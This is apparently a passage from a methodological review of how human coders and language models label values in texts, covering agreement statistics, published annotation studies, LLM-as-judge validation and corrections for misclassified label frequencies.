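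### Several labels for one text

When two coders can each assign several values to a text, they may agree on some and not others. The **Jaccard distance** between their sets of labels is the number of labels that only one coder chose, divided by the total number of distinct labels the two coders chose.

One reader of the career advice to the woman with the insurance job chose *financial security*, *prudence* and *personal growth*. The other chose *financial security* and *autonomy*. One of the four labels appears in both sets, so the Jaccard distance is 0.75.

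**MASI** is stricter when each coder has a label that the other lacks. It multiplies the Jaccard similarity (here 1/4) by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and by 0 if they have nothing in common. Here each set has a label that the other lacks, so the similarity is 1/4 × 1/3, or 0.08, and the distance is 0.92. If the second reader had chosen only *financial security* and *prudence*, the first reader's set would contain the second's, and the similarity would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The multiplier would be higher because the second reader would have omitted a label without adding a different one.

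Krippendorff's alpha can use either distance to measure disagreement, and both distances change with the tier. Under Schwartz's 19 values, both readers chose personal security but different kinds of self-direction, so the Jaccard distance is 0.67. Under the ten values, their sets are identical and the distance is 0.

### Agreement in three value studies

#### News and manifestos in nine languages

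Scharfbillig and colleagues labelled Touché's collection of 2,648 news articles and party manifestos. Their 66 coders were all researchers with experience studying values. They worked through a guide to the 19 values and practised on flashcards of increasing difficulty, then coded the same political speech and discussed the results. During the year of coding, the language team leaders met weekly to settle difficult cases and update the guide.

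Coders highlighted a passage and then chose its value. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the 19 values and 0.55 for the ten broader values. The small rise suggests that most disagreements were between quite different values rather than closely related ones, such as personal and societal security. Agreement varied far more by language than by tier. For the ten values, alpha was 0.70 in Greek and 0.69 in French, but 0.41 in English and 0.37 in German.

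These figures cover only passages that two coders had both highlighted, with at least half of the words in common. They exclude cases where one coder saw a value and the other saw none. Agreement on whether a sentence expresses any value could therefore be lower or higher than the reported alpha.

Some disagreements depended on how much text a coder had highlighted. One example concerned a waiver of some test requirements, meant to bring in more school-bus drivers. A coder who highlighted only the part about getting children to school safely chose universalism (concern for others). Another, who also highlighted a reference to requirements "critical to safety", chose societal security.

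After the coding, 21 experts called curators resolved the disagreements. If both coders had highlighted the same passage and given it the same labels, the labels stood. Otherwise, a curator consulted the guide and earlier decisions, then chose a value, adjusted the highlighted passage or deleted the label. Teams also compared similar passages across languages. The alphas measure agreement before this stage. Measuring the reliability of the published labels would require a second set of curators to resolve the same disagreements without seeing the first set's decisions.

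#### Posts on social media

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, studied ordinary readers instead of experts. They collected posts from the feeds of 281 American users of X, used GPT-4o to select more posts that seemed to express rare values, and recruited 1,079 people to rate 5,211 of them. Each person rated 30 posts, for a total of 32,370 annotations, and a typical post had six raters. Raters scored each post from 0 to 6 on Schwartz's 19 values. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and saw the specific values only in groups they thought the post expressed. All raters first completed a short training and had to pass a test, which required only two correct answers out of four.

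Epstein and colleagues compared how two people ranked the 19 values for each post. The average rank correlation was only 0.20. One post, for example, was about how not all disabilities are visible. All its raters saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at a stranger.

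The figure of 0.20 exaggerates the disagreement. If one person gives a post a 1 for caring, another gives it a 1 for tolerance, and both give 0 for everything else, they agree on 17 of 19 values, but their correlation is slightly negative. If both give 0 for every value, the correlation is undefined, so Epstein and colleagues had to exclude these perfect agreements. On the original scale, a person's rating was on average 1.1 points from the mean of the other raters. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.6, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4.

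They then built a model that predicts how a particular person will rate a post. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people largely agreed. They also picked 25 questions that best captured how people differed, based on the answers of 51 people who had rated the same 30 posts in a separate pilot. All the main participants answered these questions too. For each value, a statistical model combined a person's 25 answers with the ratings from the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

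| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 0.29 |
| The personalised model | 0.33 |

Epstein and colleagues emphasise that people agree with the personalised model more than with each other. This is weaker evidence for individual ways of reading than it seems, because another person's ratings include random errors that a model trained on averages mostly leaves out. If all disagreement were random and two people's ratings correlated at 0.20, a perfect prediction of their shared reading would correlate with each person's ratings at about √0.20, or 0.45. A model with no personal information could then exceed the personalised model's 0.33. The improvement from 0.29 to 0.33 when personal answers are added is better evidence,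 though some of it could come from corrections that would have improved the predictions for everyone.

#### Broad values in images and text

*MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Eight people scored 600 news items and social media posts, each with an image and text, on six dimensions: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Scores ran from −2 (strongly violates the value) to +2 (strongly supports it). Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.76 for justice to 0.88 for development.

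On average, the coders' scores were identical in 85% of cases. This must mean that all eight coders gave the same score, because the kappa for development would be mathematically impossible if the figure referred to pairs. Democracy had the most identical scores, at 95.5%, compared with 88.6% for development. Its kappa was still lower than development's, because few items had much to do with democracy and chance agreement was therefore higher.

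The coders did not see any model's labels while scoring, but they already knew the items. Three models had labelled all 1,157 items in the benchmark, and the same eight people had then reviewed those labels, discussed difficult cases and agreed on final scores, changing 15.6% of them. Zhao and colleagues hadn't collected independent scores at that stage, so they drew the 600 items from the benchmark afterwards. The coders could have remembered the scores they had agreed on. The kappas show that this team can reproduce its own decisions, but using new coders or new items would be a harder test.

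#### What may account for the gap

| | Coders | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | 66 value researchers, usually two per text | 19 values | Alpha of 0.49 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 1,079 members of the public, about six per post | 19 values | Rank correlation of 0.20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 trained coders, all on every item | 6 dimensions | Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 to 0.88 |

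The three measures aren't interchangeable, so the differences between the numbers don't show exactly how much the coders differed. But the gap is too wide for the formulas alone to explain.

MAVEN's high agreement is probably due mainly to its coders' familiarity with the items. Their task was also easier, because they scored every item on six dimensions, whereas the coders of political texts had to find the relevant passage and then choose among 19 values, several of them close in meaning. Six of MAVEN's eight coders were experts, probably the same six who had helped design the categories.

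Training may explain some of the difference between the researchers and the social media users, but expertise is unlikely to explain much of it. According to earlier work that Scharfbillig and colleagues cite, experts' alphas are usually only about 0.10 higher than non-experts'. The texts also differ, since a post on X may be a single line that the reader has to interpret without knowing its author, while a manifesto gives reasons for its policies. But selecting texts for clarity doesn't guarantee high agreement, as Chetvergov and colleagues' Russian study showed.

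### Mistakes or different readings?

Researchers disagree about what to do when agreement is low. The traditional view is that the text has a correct label, and that coders miss it because they are careless or poorly trained, or because the codebook is vague, so the remedy is better rules, more practice and an expert to settle the remaining cases. Supporters of *perspectivism* argue that people can reasonably read the same text differently, and that forcing them to agree discards information about how people interpret it.

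*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how gaps in a codebook can lead coders to disagree. In the study, 24 language students coded sentences from TED talks, first for whether a sentence evaluates anything, and then for whether it expresses a feeling, judges a person or appraises a thing. Agreement was moderate at best on the first question and usually lower on the second. In one sentence, a speaker reports that biologists get "furious" at a claim because there is "absolutely no evidence" for it. One student labelled only the fury and another only the remark about evidence, although the instructions allowed several labels per sentence. The researchers suggest dividing sentences like this into clauses before coding. The instructions also didn't specify whether explicit or implicit meaning should take priority. Imamovic and colleagues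 partly blame tiredness and uneven English as well, and the students had no chance to discuss their labels.

The nine-language study also gives some support to the traditional view. All its teams used the same theory and guide, yet alpha was nearly twice as high in Greek as in German. If disagreement came only from the nature of values, we would expect the teams' alphas to be closer. But the teams also read different texts, and the five Greek coders may have developed shared habits that another Greek team wouldn't follow.

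The best evidence for perspectivism comes from Epstein and colleagues. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Random errors wouldn't follow people's own priorities like this. But some of these people may have been projecting their values onto the posts, in which case their readings may not be worth keeping, even if the bias is predictable.

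#### Separating the causes

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a label down into parts:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that coder *i* gives text *j* on occasion *t*, and μ_j is the text's true label. The other terms are the difficulty of the text (β_j), the coder's lasting tendencies (ρ_i), such as applying the "security" label too often, and momentary noise (σ_ijt), such as missing a line. Chew and colleagues also develop a version in which the true label can differ between coders, in keeping with the perspectivist view.

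If each coder labels a text only once, lasting differences between coders are hard to tell apart from noise. The most useful test is to have the same people code the same texts again, after long enough to forget their first answers. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people did this with images after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different people. These correlations fall short of perfect agreement by 0.21 and 0.33, so roughly two thirds of the shortfall between people would remain even if one person had done all the scoring. The other third could reflect lasting differences between people.

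The same test can give a much worse result. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each a function, such as *exchange* or *disruption*. The expert repeated the task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement on where episodes began was fairly good, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but for the functions kappa was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. Shvets sees the changes as a sign of human interpretation. In a study of values, they would be a warning, because a difference between two coders isn't evidence that their perspectives differ if each coder's own labels would change as much within a month. This was a single reader working from category names without definitions, so a value coder with a proper codebook might well be more consistent.

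Recoding can also change how much coders agree. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their first scores for these texts had hardly correlated, but their second scores had a correlation of 0.68, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. This doesn't necessarily mean that they converged on the right answer, because the texts seem to have included many on which their first scores were unusually far apart. Such gaps tend to shrink on a second attempt even if the annotators have learned nothing. Rescoring a random sample of texts avoids this problem.

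A coder can also be consistently wrong, for example by misremembering a definition. Asking coders to explain their labels helps reveal such errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label, then later reviewed their own explanations and each other's. If annotators reject their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake. If they stand by it and others accept the explanation, the text probably allows more than one reading. Many of the apparent differences in interpretation turned out to be errors.

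To test the codebook, a researcher can rewrite the rule that caused the most disagreement and have the coders apply it to new texts. If agreement rises, the old wording was at least part of the problem. The texts must be new because coders may remember the decision on a text they have already discussed.

Low agreement usually has several of these causes at once, so researchers should start with the easiest to fix by improving the codebook and removing labels that coders themselves withdraw. How to handle the remaining disagreements depends on the research question. An expert can reasonably settle them in a study of whether manifestos express Schwartz's values, which needs one label per sentence because it applies his definitions. A study of how posts come across to readers needs the individual labels, because the differences between readers are part of what it measures. In both cases, researchers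 should publish each coder's original labels, since nobody can recover them from the final ones.

### How much agreement is enough

In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch called kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, but researchers still use them, along with other cut-offs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable, while Scharfbillig and colleagues compare their results with a common threshold of 0.667.

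Such cut-offs mean little on their own. For the two coders with four values, kappa was 0.47, 0.62 or 0.84, depending on the tier and the credit given for near misses, so agreement on the same labels could be called moderate, substantial or almost perfect. James reports that critics want to replace fixed cut-offs with a comparison against repeated rounds of the same coding task, which would at least show how much agreement is achievable for those texts.

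High agreement doesn't make labels correct. Two coders who mark security whenever they see the word "safe" will agree perfectly, and both will wrongly count "a safe bet" as security. In the study by Imamovic and colleagues, the students agreed with each other most on talks about entertainment, education, politics and technology. With an experienced linguist's labels included, agreement on the entertainment talks was among the lowest. The linguist coded only 40 sentences per topic, so this is a weak result, but it shows how coders can share a misunderstanding.

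The agreement a study needs depends on how it will use the labels. To say what a single post expresses, each label has to be reliable. If the study uses the average of several coders, individual labels can be much noisier. When the disagreements are random, the reliability of an average of *k* coders is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one coder. With *r* at 0.20, six coders give 0.60 and 16 give 0.80. This doesn't help if the coders disagree because they read the text differently. If half of the readers see humility in a post and half see none, more coders will only produce a more precise average that describes neither half.

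For comparisons between groups, it matters more whether coders make mistakes at the same rate in each group. Suppose that party A expresses tradition in 20% of its sentences and party B in 10%. Coders who miss half of the cases in both would record 10% and 5%, which preserves the ranking. If they miss 60% of A's cases but only 10% of B's, perhaps because A's references are subtler, they would record 8% and 9%, which reverses it. An overall kappa can't reveal this difference in error rates. Researchers should calculate agreement separately for each party and have an expert check a sample from both, because coders who all miss the same subtle references will still agree.

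## Measuring agreement between models and human coders

Researchers can check a model's labels against human judgement in two ways. In **verification**, people see the labels and decide whether they are acceptable. In **blind coding**, people label the same texts without seeing the model's labels, and researchers measure how well the two sets match. Verification is quicker and usually gives much higher agreement figures.

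### Why verification gives higher figures

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues had six reviewers verify Claude's output on 80 conversations. They asked the reviewers to think of the values they would have listed themselves, check that Claude's list covered them, and check that its written reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little. The reviewers accepted 98.8% of the outputs for AI values, 93.8% for the users' values and 90.0% for the classification of Claude's response as support, resistance and so on. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

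It is easier to accept a plausible list of values than to produce the same list independently. Suppose eight values could reasonably describe an answer and each coder lists four of them. Two coders who choose at random from the eight will share two values on average, or half of their labels. Yet each would always accept the other's list, because all eight values are reasonable. The two readers of the career advice were in a similar position.

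The 98.8% figure is good evidence that Claude's lists rarely contained anything absurd. It represents 79 of 80 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to almost 100%. But users had submitted these conversations as feedback, so they may differ from ordinary ones. Eighty conversations are also too few to test the rare labels that make up most of the taxonomy. And the figure doesn't show that another coder would find helpfulness as often as Claude did.

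Having annotators verify a model's output is also a poor way to find what the model missed. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 configurations of language models and compared several automatic scorers on their answers. One scorer extracts short statements that reveal a value, then uses the model ValueLlama to classify which values they support or oppose. In its developers' tests, trained annotators accepted more than 85% of the extracted statements. For *STONIC*, three annotators instead labelled each of Schwartz's ten values as present or absent in 200 answers. The scorer's F1 against their majority labels was only 0.33.

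This scorer found no value in 47% of the full set of answers. Checking the statements it extracts can't reveal the ones it leaves out. Missed values probably don't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different texts and ValueLlama was built to classify support and opposition, not presence.

Reviewers can turn verification into blind coding at little extra cost by writing down their own labels before they see the model's.

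### A sound test

A researcher who wants to know whether a model can replace human coders could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside the test texts before writing the prompt, and use other texts to improve it.
2. Draw the test texts at random from every model, language or party that the study will compare. Then add texts that are likely to express rare values.
3. Have at least three people label each test text without seeing the model's labels or each other's.
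4. Compare each person with the others in the same way as the model, to get a human baseline.
5. Report precision and recall for every value and every tier, with the number of texts behind each figure.
6. Run the final prompt on the test texts once. If the results lead to changes in the prompt, test it again on new texts.

The extra texts in step 2 can make rare values look easier to find than they are. Suppose a model labels 200 of 10,000 texts with *humility*. Coders read 100 of those texts and 400 of the remaining 9,800. They find humility in 70 of the first group and 2 of the second. The model seems to have found 70 of 72 cases, or 97%.

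But the coders read half of the texts labelled with humility and only about 4% of the rest. Scaling these counts up to the full collection gives 140 cases among the labelled texts and 49 among the others, so the model's estimated recall is 140/189, or 74%. This figure is rough because the estimate of 49 missed cases is based on two texts. The coders would have to read many more unlabelled texts to estimate recall precisely.

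For the human baseline in step 4, researchers can compare each coder's labels with the majority label of the other coders. Including a coder's own vote in the majority would inflate that coder's agreement with it.

### When models match human agreement

The broadest comparison of this kind is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026). They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. All three, who were doctoral students, coded every text without discussing any of them, and 13 language models used the same codebooks.

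Agreement among the three human coders varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning, 0.46 for moral rhetoric (perhaps the concept closest to values) and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The models' agreement with the human coders followed a similar pattern. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

| Tasks | Alpha between people | Alpha between models and people |
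|---|---|---|
| The seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| The seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The same texts were also difficult for both people and models. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched one coder on 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed and 66% of texts where they didn't. For two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists, who agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% on the texts where the models agreed least. Disagreement among models is therefore an inexpensive way to find texts that people should read.

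The choice of human coders also affects measured agreement. The 165 members of the public whom Nakamura and colleagues recruited online agreed with the three doctoral students much less than the newer models did. A study that tests a model only against labels from such recruits may count the recruits' mistakes as the model's.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the person isn't automatically right. The evidence supports this well for these tasks, although they note that their coders had no training or practice, so an experienced team would probably have set a higher standard. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped to draft the codebooks, which could have biased the results. However, the best models also did about as well as people in three further studies with codebooks written by other researchers.

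#### Why a match does not prove validity

A model that agrees with human coders as well as they agree with each other is about as *reliable* as a human coder. Its labels still may not be *valid*, meaning that they measure what the researcher intends, because models and people can make the same mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues make a similar point about keyword-counting rules, which anyone can replicate but which usually fail to capture the concept.

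The human standard can also be very low. On the seven harder tasks, human coders reach an alpha of 0.28, so a study would be unreliable whether it used their labels or those of a model that matched their reliability.

A better codebook may help more than a better model. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to their instructions for identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics, and alpha between the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached 0.54 to 0.64, but two of the smaller ones did worse with the longer instructions. The gain might be smaller with new coders and new texts, because everyone recoded the same texts and the three human coders had written the new rules themselves.

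#### Similar agreement, different errors

A model can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still favour certain values. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, used 12 interviews from China, of about two hours each, about people's hopes, anxieties and families. Six experts independently chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each interview, and a majority vote determined the top three. Alpha among the experts was 0.389. Four open models, each run with eight combinations of prompt and method of dividing the text, also chose three values per interview.

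| Coder | Overlap with the top three (F1) | Agreement on their ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, against the other experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.9 | 17.9 |

An F1 of 58 means that an expert agreed with the others on about 1.7 of three values. Two random choices of three values from ten would share 0.9 on average, for an F1 of 30, so both the experts and Qwen3 did much better than chance. The 1.6-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful, given only 12 interviews and scores that varied by more than 20 points. The experts' advantage in ranking the values is larger, but it also comes from only 12 interviews.

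Kostina and colleagues also combined the answers of three models at a time, which raised F1 by eight to ten points over the average single model. DeepSeek's low score reduced that average to about 46, so the combined answers scored about 55, no better than Qwen3 alone.

All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that this could be a useful second perspective as well as a possible bias. A bias seems more likely, because the models share it and people who are asked about their anxieties will mention danger and money whatever they value most. An F1 score close to the experts' doesn't reveal this problem, so researchers also need to compare how often people and models use each label, especially if they plan to publish those frequencies.

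### People's own answers as the standard

Researchers can compare a model's labels with what a text's author says about their own values, rather than with other readers' labels. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a friendly chatbot over several weeks, sending an average of about 160 messages each. They also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire for the 19 values, on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their chats.

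The model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Random answers on a six-point scale would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time, if both sides used every point equally. But people tend to rate most values favourably, and a program that always answered 5 would be within one point of every 4, 5 and 6. If those made up 70% of people's answers, the program would be within one point more often than the model.

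Across the values, the model's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with people's own scores. Part of this could come from priorities that most people share, such as caring about friends more than about power. A better baseline would assign each participant the average answers of the other 19. The model would have to beat this baseline to show it had learned something about the individual.

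#### Which standard is right

When Yun and colleagues showed participants the two value profiles without saying which was which, 15 preferred the one from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. Neither profile was always accurate. One woman realised that she had misread some of the questions about leadership, which the model had interpreted correctly. Another participant thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale.

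The model mistakenly treated silence about a topic as a lack of interest in it. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the model's explanation, he began to think the model was right. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a sincere answer because the explanation was fluent. Reviewers who verify a model's output run the same risk if they read its reasoning before making up their own minds.

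In another case, the scores differed because the value was understood differently. A woman had given caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. She thought the model's score was fair in a way, since she cares about nature but does little for it.

The right standard depends on whether the claim is about the values expressed in the chats or the values the person holds. A researcher studying expressed values needs people to code the chats blind. The questionnaire is the wrong standard for this, because someone may care deeply about tradition and never mention it to a chatbot. It is the better standard for the values a person holds, despite its faults, because a few weeks of small talk cover only part of a person's life.

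Comparing the model's scores with both questionnaires and human coders' scores would show where the errors come from. If human coders read the same chats and their scores correlated at 0.60 with the questionnaires, the model's 0.58 would be about as good as a human reader's, and most of the shortfall would come from what the chats leave out. If the coders reached 0.80, the model would be misreading the chats. Coders and models should be able to answer "no evidence" instead of giving a low score to a value that never came up.

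### Similar rankings from different labels

Researchers sometimes defend their labels by showing that several scorers rank the models in the same order. *STONIC* illustrates why this can be weak evidence.

The three annotators who labelled the 200 answers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.415 on whether each value was present, with raw agreement of 74%. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the annotators' majority labels with the results of three scorers. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a higher score to an answer that contains a value than to one that doesn't (0.5 for guessing).

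| Scorer | Answers | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Extracted statements, labelled by DeBERTa | 200 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Extracted statements, labelled by ValueLlama | 200 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

FULCRA agreed most closely with the annotators, although its score covers fewer than half of the answers. It is much less useful for identifying an answer's *main* value, because it finds several values in nearly every answer and usually gives the top two nearly equal scores.

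The full audit used five scorers. Two of them applied DeBERTa directly to the text, one sentence by sentence and the other all at once, and they gave the same top value for 82% of answers. FULCRA and ValueLlama each matched the sentence-by-sentence version on only about a third of answers.

Despite this, all five scorers ranked the models in nearly the same order of consistency across tasks, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the main scorer's ranking and the others. Half of the consistency formula came from the models' own ratings and choices, which don't involve a scorer, so this half was identical in all five rankings. The share of usable answers was also similar. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore say that the matching ranks can't validate the labels.

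The scorers disagreed much more about which values the models express. Universalism was among the three most prominent values when DeBERTa labelled the extracted statements, but second to last when ValueLlama did. This is probably mainly because ValueLlama rarely detected universalism, rather than because it measures support while DeBERTa measures presence. When ValueLlama did detect universalism, it nearly always judged it to be supported.

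As with human coders, a ranking of models can still be correct when many labels are wrong, if the error rates are the same for every model. Blind human labels for a sample of each model's outputs can test whether the rates are the same. Adding more scorers may only repeat a mistake they all share.

### Models that label their own answers

A scorer from the same family as the model it labels, like Claude in *Values in the Wild*, might favour that model's outputs or might just interpret them as that model would. For example, a model trained to treat long lists of caveats as honest may write such lists and also label them *honesty*, where a human coder would choose *caution*.

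*STONIC* provides some indirect evidence of favouritism. Chetvergov and colleagues had models choose between an answer they had written earlier and a ready-made alternative, presenting each pair in both orders. They scored a choice as 1 if the model picked its own answer both times, −1 if it picked the alternative both times and 0 if it switched. All 17 configurations with enough usable data preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. But a model may choose its own answer because it is fuller than the alternative, or because it still fits how the model interprets the problem. The test also measured only which answer models preferred, so it does not show that they would give their own answers more flattering labels.

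Researchers can test for biased labels directly by having scorers from two families label texts from both. In this invented example, the figures are the share of texts labelled *honesty*:

| Who assigns the labels | Texts by model A | Texts by model B |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer from A's family | 30% | 20% |
| A scorer from B's family | 24% | 22% |
| People, coding blind | 23% | 21% |

The gap between the models is ten points with A's scorer and two with B's. Without the human labels in the last row, it would be unclear whether A's scorer overstates the gap or B's understates it. Those labels suggest that A's scorer favours its own family.

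A scorer from a third developer is a reasonable substitute if human coding is too expensive. It removes any bias toward A or B, but not a bias that models from all developers share. The overuse of security in the Chinese interviews may be a bias of this kind.

### Correcting the frequencies

Even an accurate scorer can give a badly wrong estimate of how common a rare value is. Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts express humility. Suppose also that the scorer has a **sensitivity** of 80%, meaning it finds 80% of the texts that express the value, and a **specificity** of 95%, meaning it correctly leaves 95% of the other texts unlabeled.

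| | Texts | Labelled *humility* |
|---|---|---|
| Express humility | 500 | 400 |
| Don't express it | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 875 |

The scorer labels 8.75% of the texts as expressing the value, but only 5% do. Of its 875 labels, 475, or 54%, are wrong. The false labels outnumber the correct ones because 19 times as many texts lack the value as express it.

If the researcher knows the two error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share:

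true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the reported share as the sum of the correct and false labels, then solving for the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for language models, with error rates estimated from texts that people have labelled.

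The correction applies only to the total. The 475 false labels are still in the data, so a researcher who picks examples from the labelled texts will pick a falsely labelled one more than half of the time.

#### When the correction fails

The error rates are too uncertain to give a precise corrected share. If coders estimate a specificity of 95% from 400 texts that don't express the value, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The reported share of 8.75% corrects to 5% if the specificity is 95%, but to 2.4% if it is 93% and 7.5% if it is 97%.

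Researchers should publish an interval that includes the uncertainty in the model's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and estimated the model's two error rates from 164 pairs that people had labelled. It then recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying the sample of papers and both error rates each time.

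**The scorer is barely better than guessing.** The correction requires a scorer that does better than chance (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is close to zero for a scorer that barely beats chance. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60%, the divisor is 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in such cases.

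**The correction can fail when the scorer reports very few cases.** If the scorer in the humility example had reported 4%, the corrected share would be −1.3%, an impossible value. A report of zero is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the value is absent or that the scorer fails to detect it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that reported no failures in a batch of an automated agent's conversations, and concludes that only independent human labels could set an upper limit on the number of failures.

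**The error rates come from a different unit or tier.** A sensitivity measured on whole conversations can't be used to correct a share of sentences. Likewise, error rates for the conservation group can't be used to correct the share of security, because they don't count cases where a scorer confuses security with tradition, another value in that group.

**People don't agree on the true labels.** The formula treats the human labels as correct. If the coders' kappa is about 0.4, as in *STONIC*, the corrected share is at best an estimate of what the majority of those coders would have reported. Nakamura and colleagues suggest giving a range instead. If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 180 of the others express the value, the share is between 18% (counting none of the ambiguous texts) and 28% (counting all of them). They use disagreement among models to estimate which texts are ambiguous,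 and check a random sample by hand.

**The error rates differ between the groups compared.** This failure matters most for studies that compare models or languages. Suppose that models A and B both express humility in 5% of their answers, but B's answers are longer and the scorer produces more false positives on them. The scorer's specificity is 95% for A and 90% for B, and its sensitivity is 80% for both. It therefore labels 8.75% of A's answers and 13.5% of B's as expressing humility. If the researcher measures the error rates on A's answers and uses them to correct both shares, the results are 5% for A and 11.3% for B, so B seems to express humility more than twice as often as A. Using B's own error rates corrects its share to 5%.

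*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that doesn't need separate error rates. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of one model's answers. The researcher takes the rate they found, adds the scorer's rate for all the answers, and subtracts the scorer's rate for the sample. If people find humility in 6% of the sample, and the scorer's rate is 9.5% for the sample and 8.75% for all the answers, the estimate is 6 + 8.75 − 9.5, or 5.25%. Each model or language needs its own random sample, so A's error rates can't be used for B.

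## From coded texts to claims about a model

Even when the labels are accurate, one model can express caution more often than another without valuing it more, because the two may have different mixes of conversations. Suppose that models A and B both express caution in 50% of medical conversations and 10% of all others, but that 40% of A's conversations are medical and only 10% of B's are. Then A's overall share is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26%, and B's is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14%, although they behave the same way in each type of conversation.

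At a minimum, "this model values caution" means that the model tends to be cautious in many situations, even when users don't ask for it, and in more than one kind of task. This minimal claim doesn't require the model to have convictions, but labels alone still can't establish it.

### What the claim needs

The simplest way to make models comparable is to give them the same prompts. Anthropic did this by giving twelve models from several developers scenarios that set one value against another. But invented scenarios may differ from what people really ask. Researchers who use real conversations instead have to control for the task and the user. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude often repeats values that users bring up, so a model with anxious users could look cautious.

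Researchers also need repeated samples, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. If a model expresses caution in 60% of its answers to a question, two of those answers will differ in whether they express caution 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single answer from each of two models therefore gives almost no evidence about how the models differ. Asking the question many times, in several wordings, shows how often a model expresses caution and whether that depends on one phrase.

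Finally, a claim about a model's values needs evidence beyond the wording of its answers. A model that ends every reply with "please consult a professional" expresses caution, but it may still recommend the riskier of two treatments. If it values caution, it should tend to choose the safer option and to rate safe advice highly when someone else wrote it. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude both directly and as requests for advice. This design lets a researcher compare the opinions a model states with the advice it gives on the same subject.

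### Anthropic's four axes

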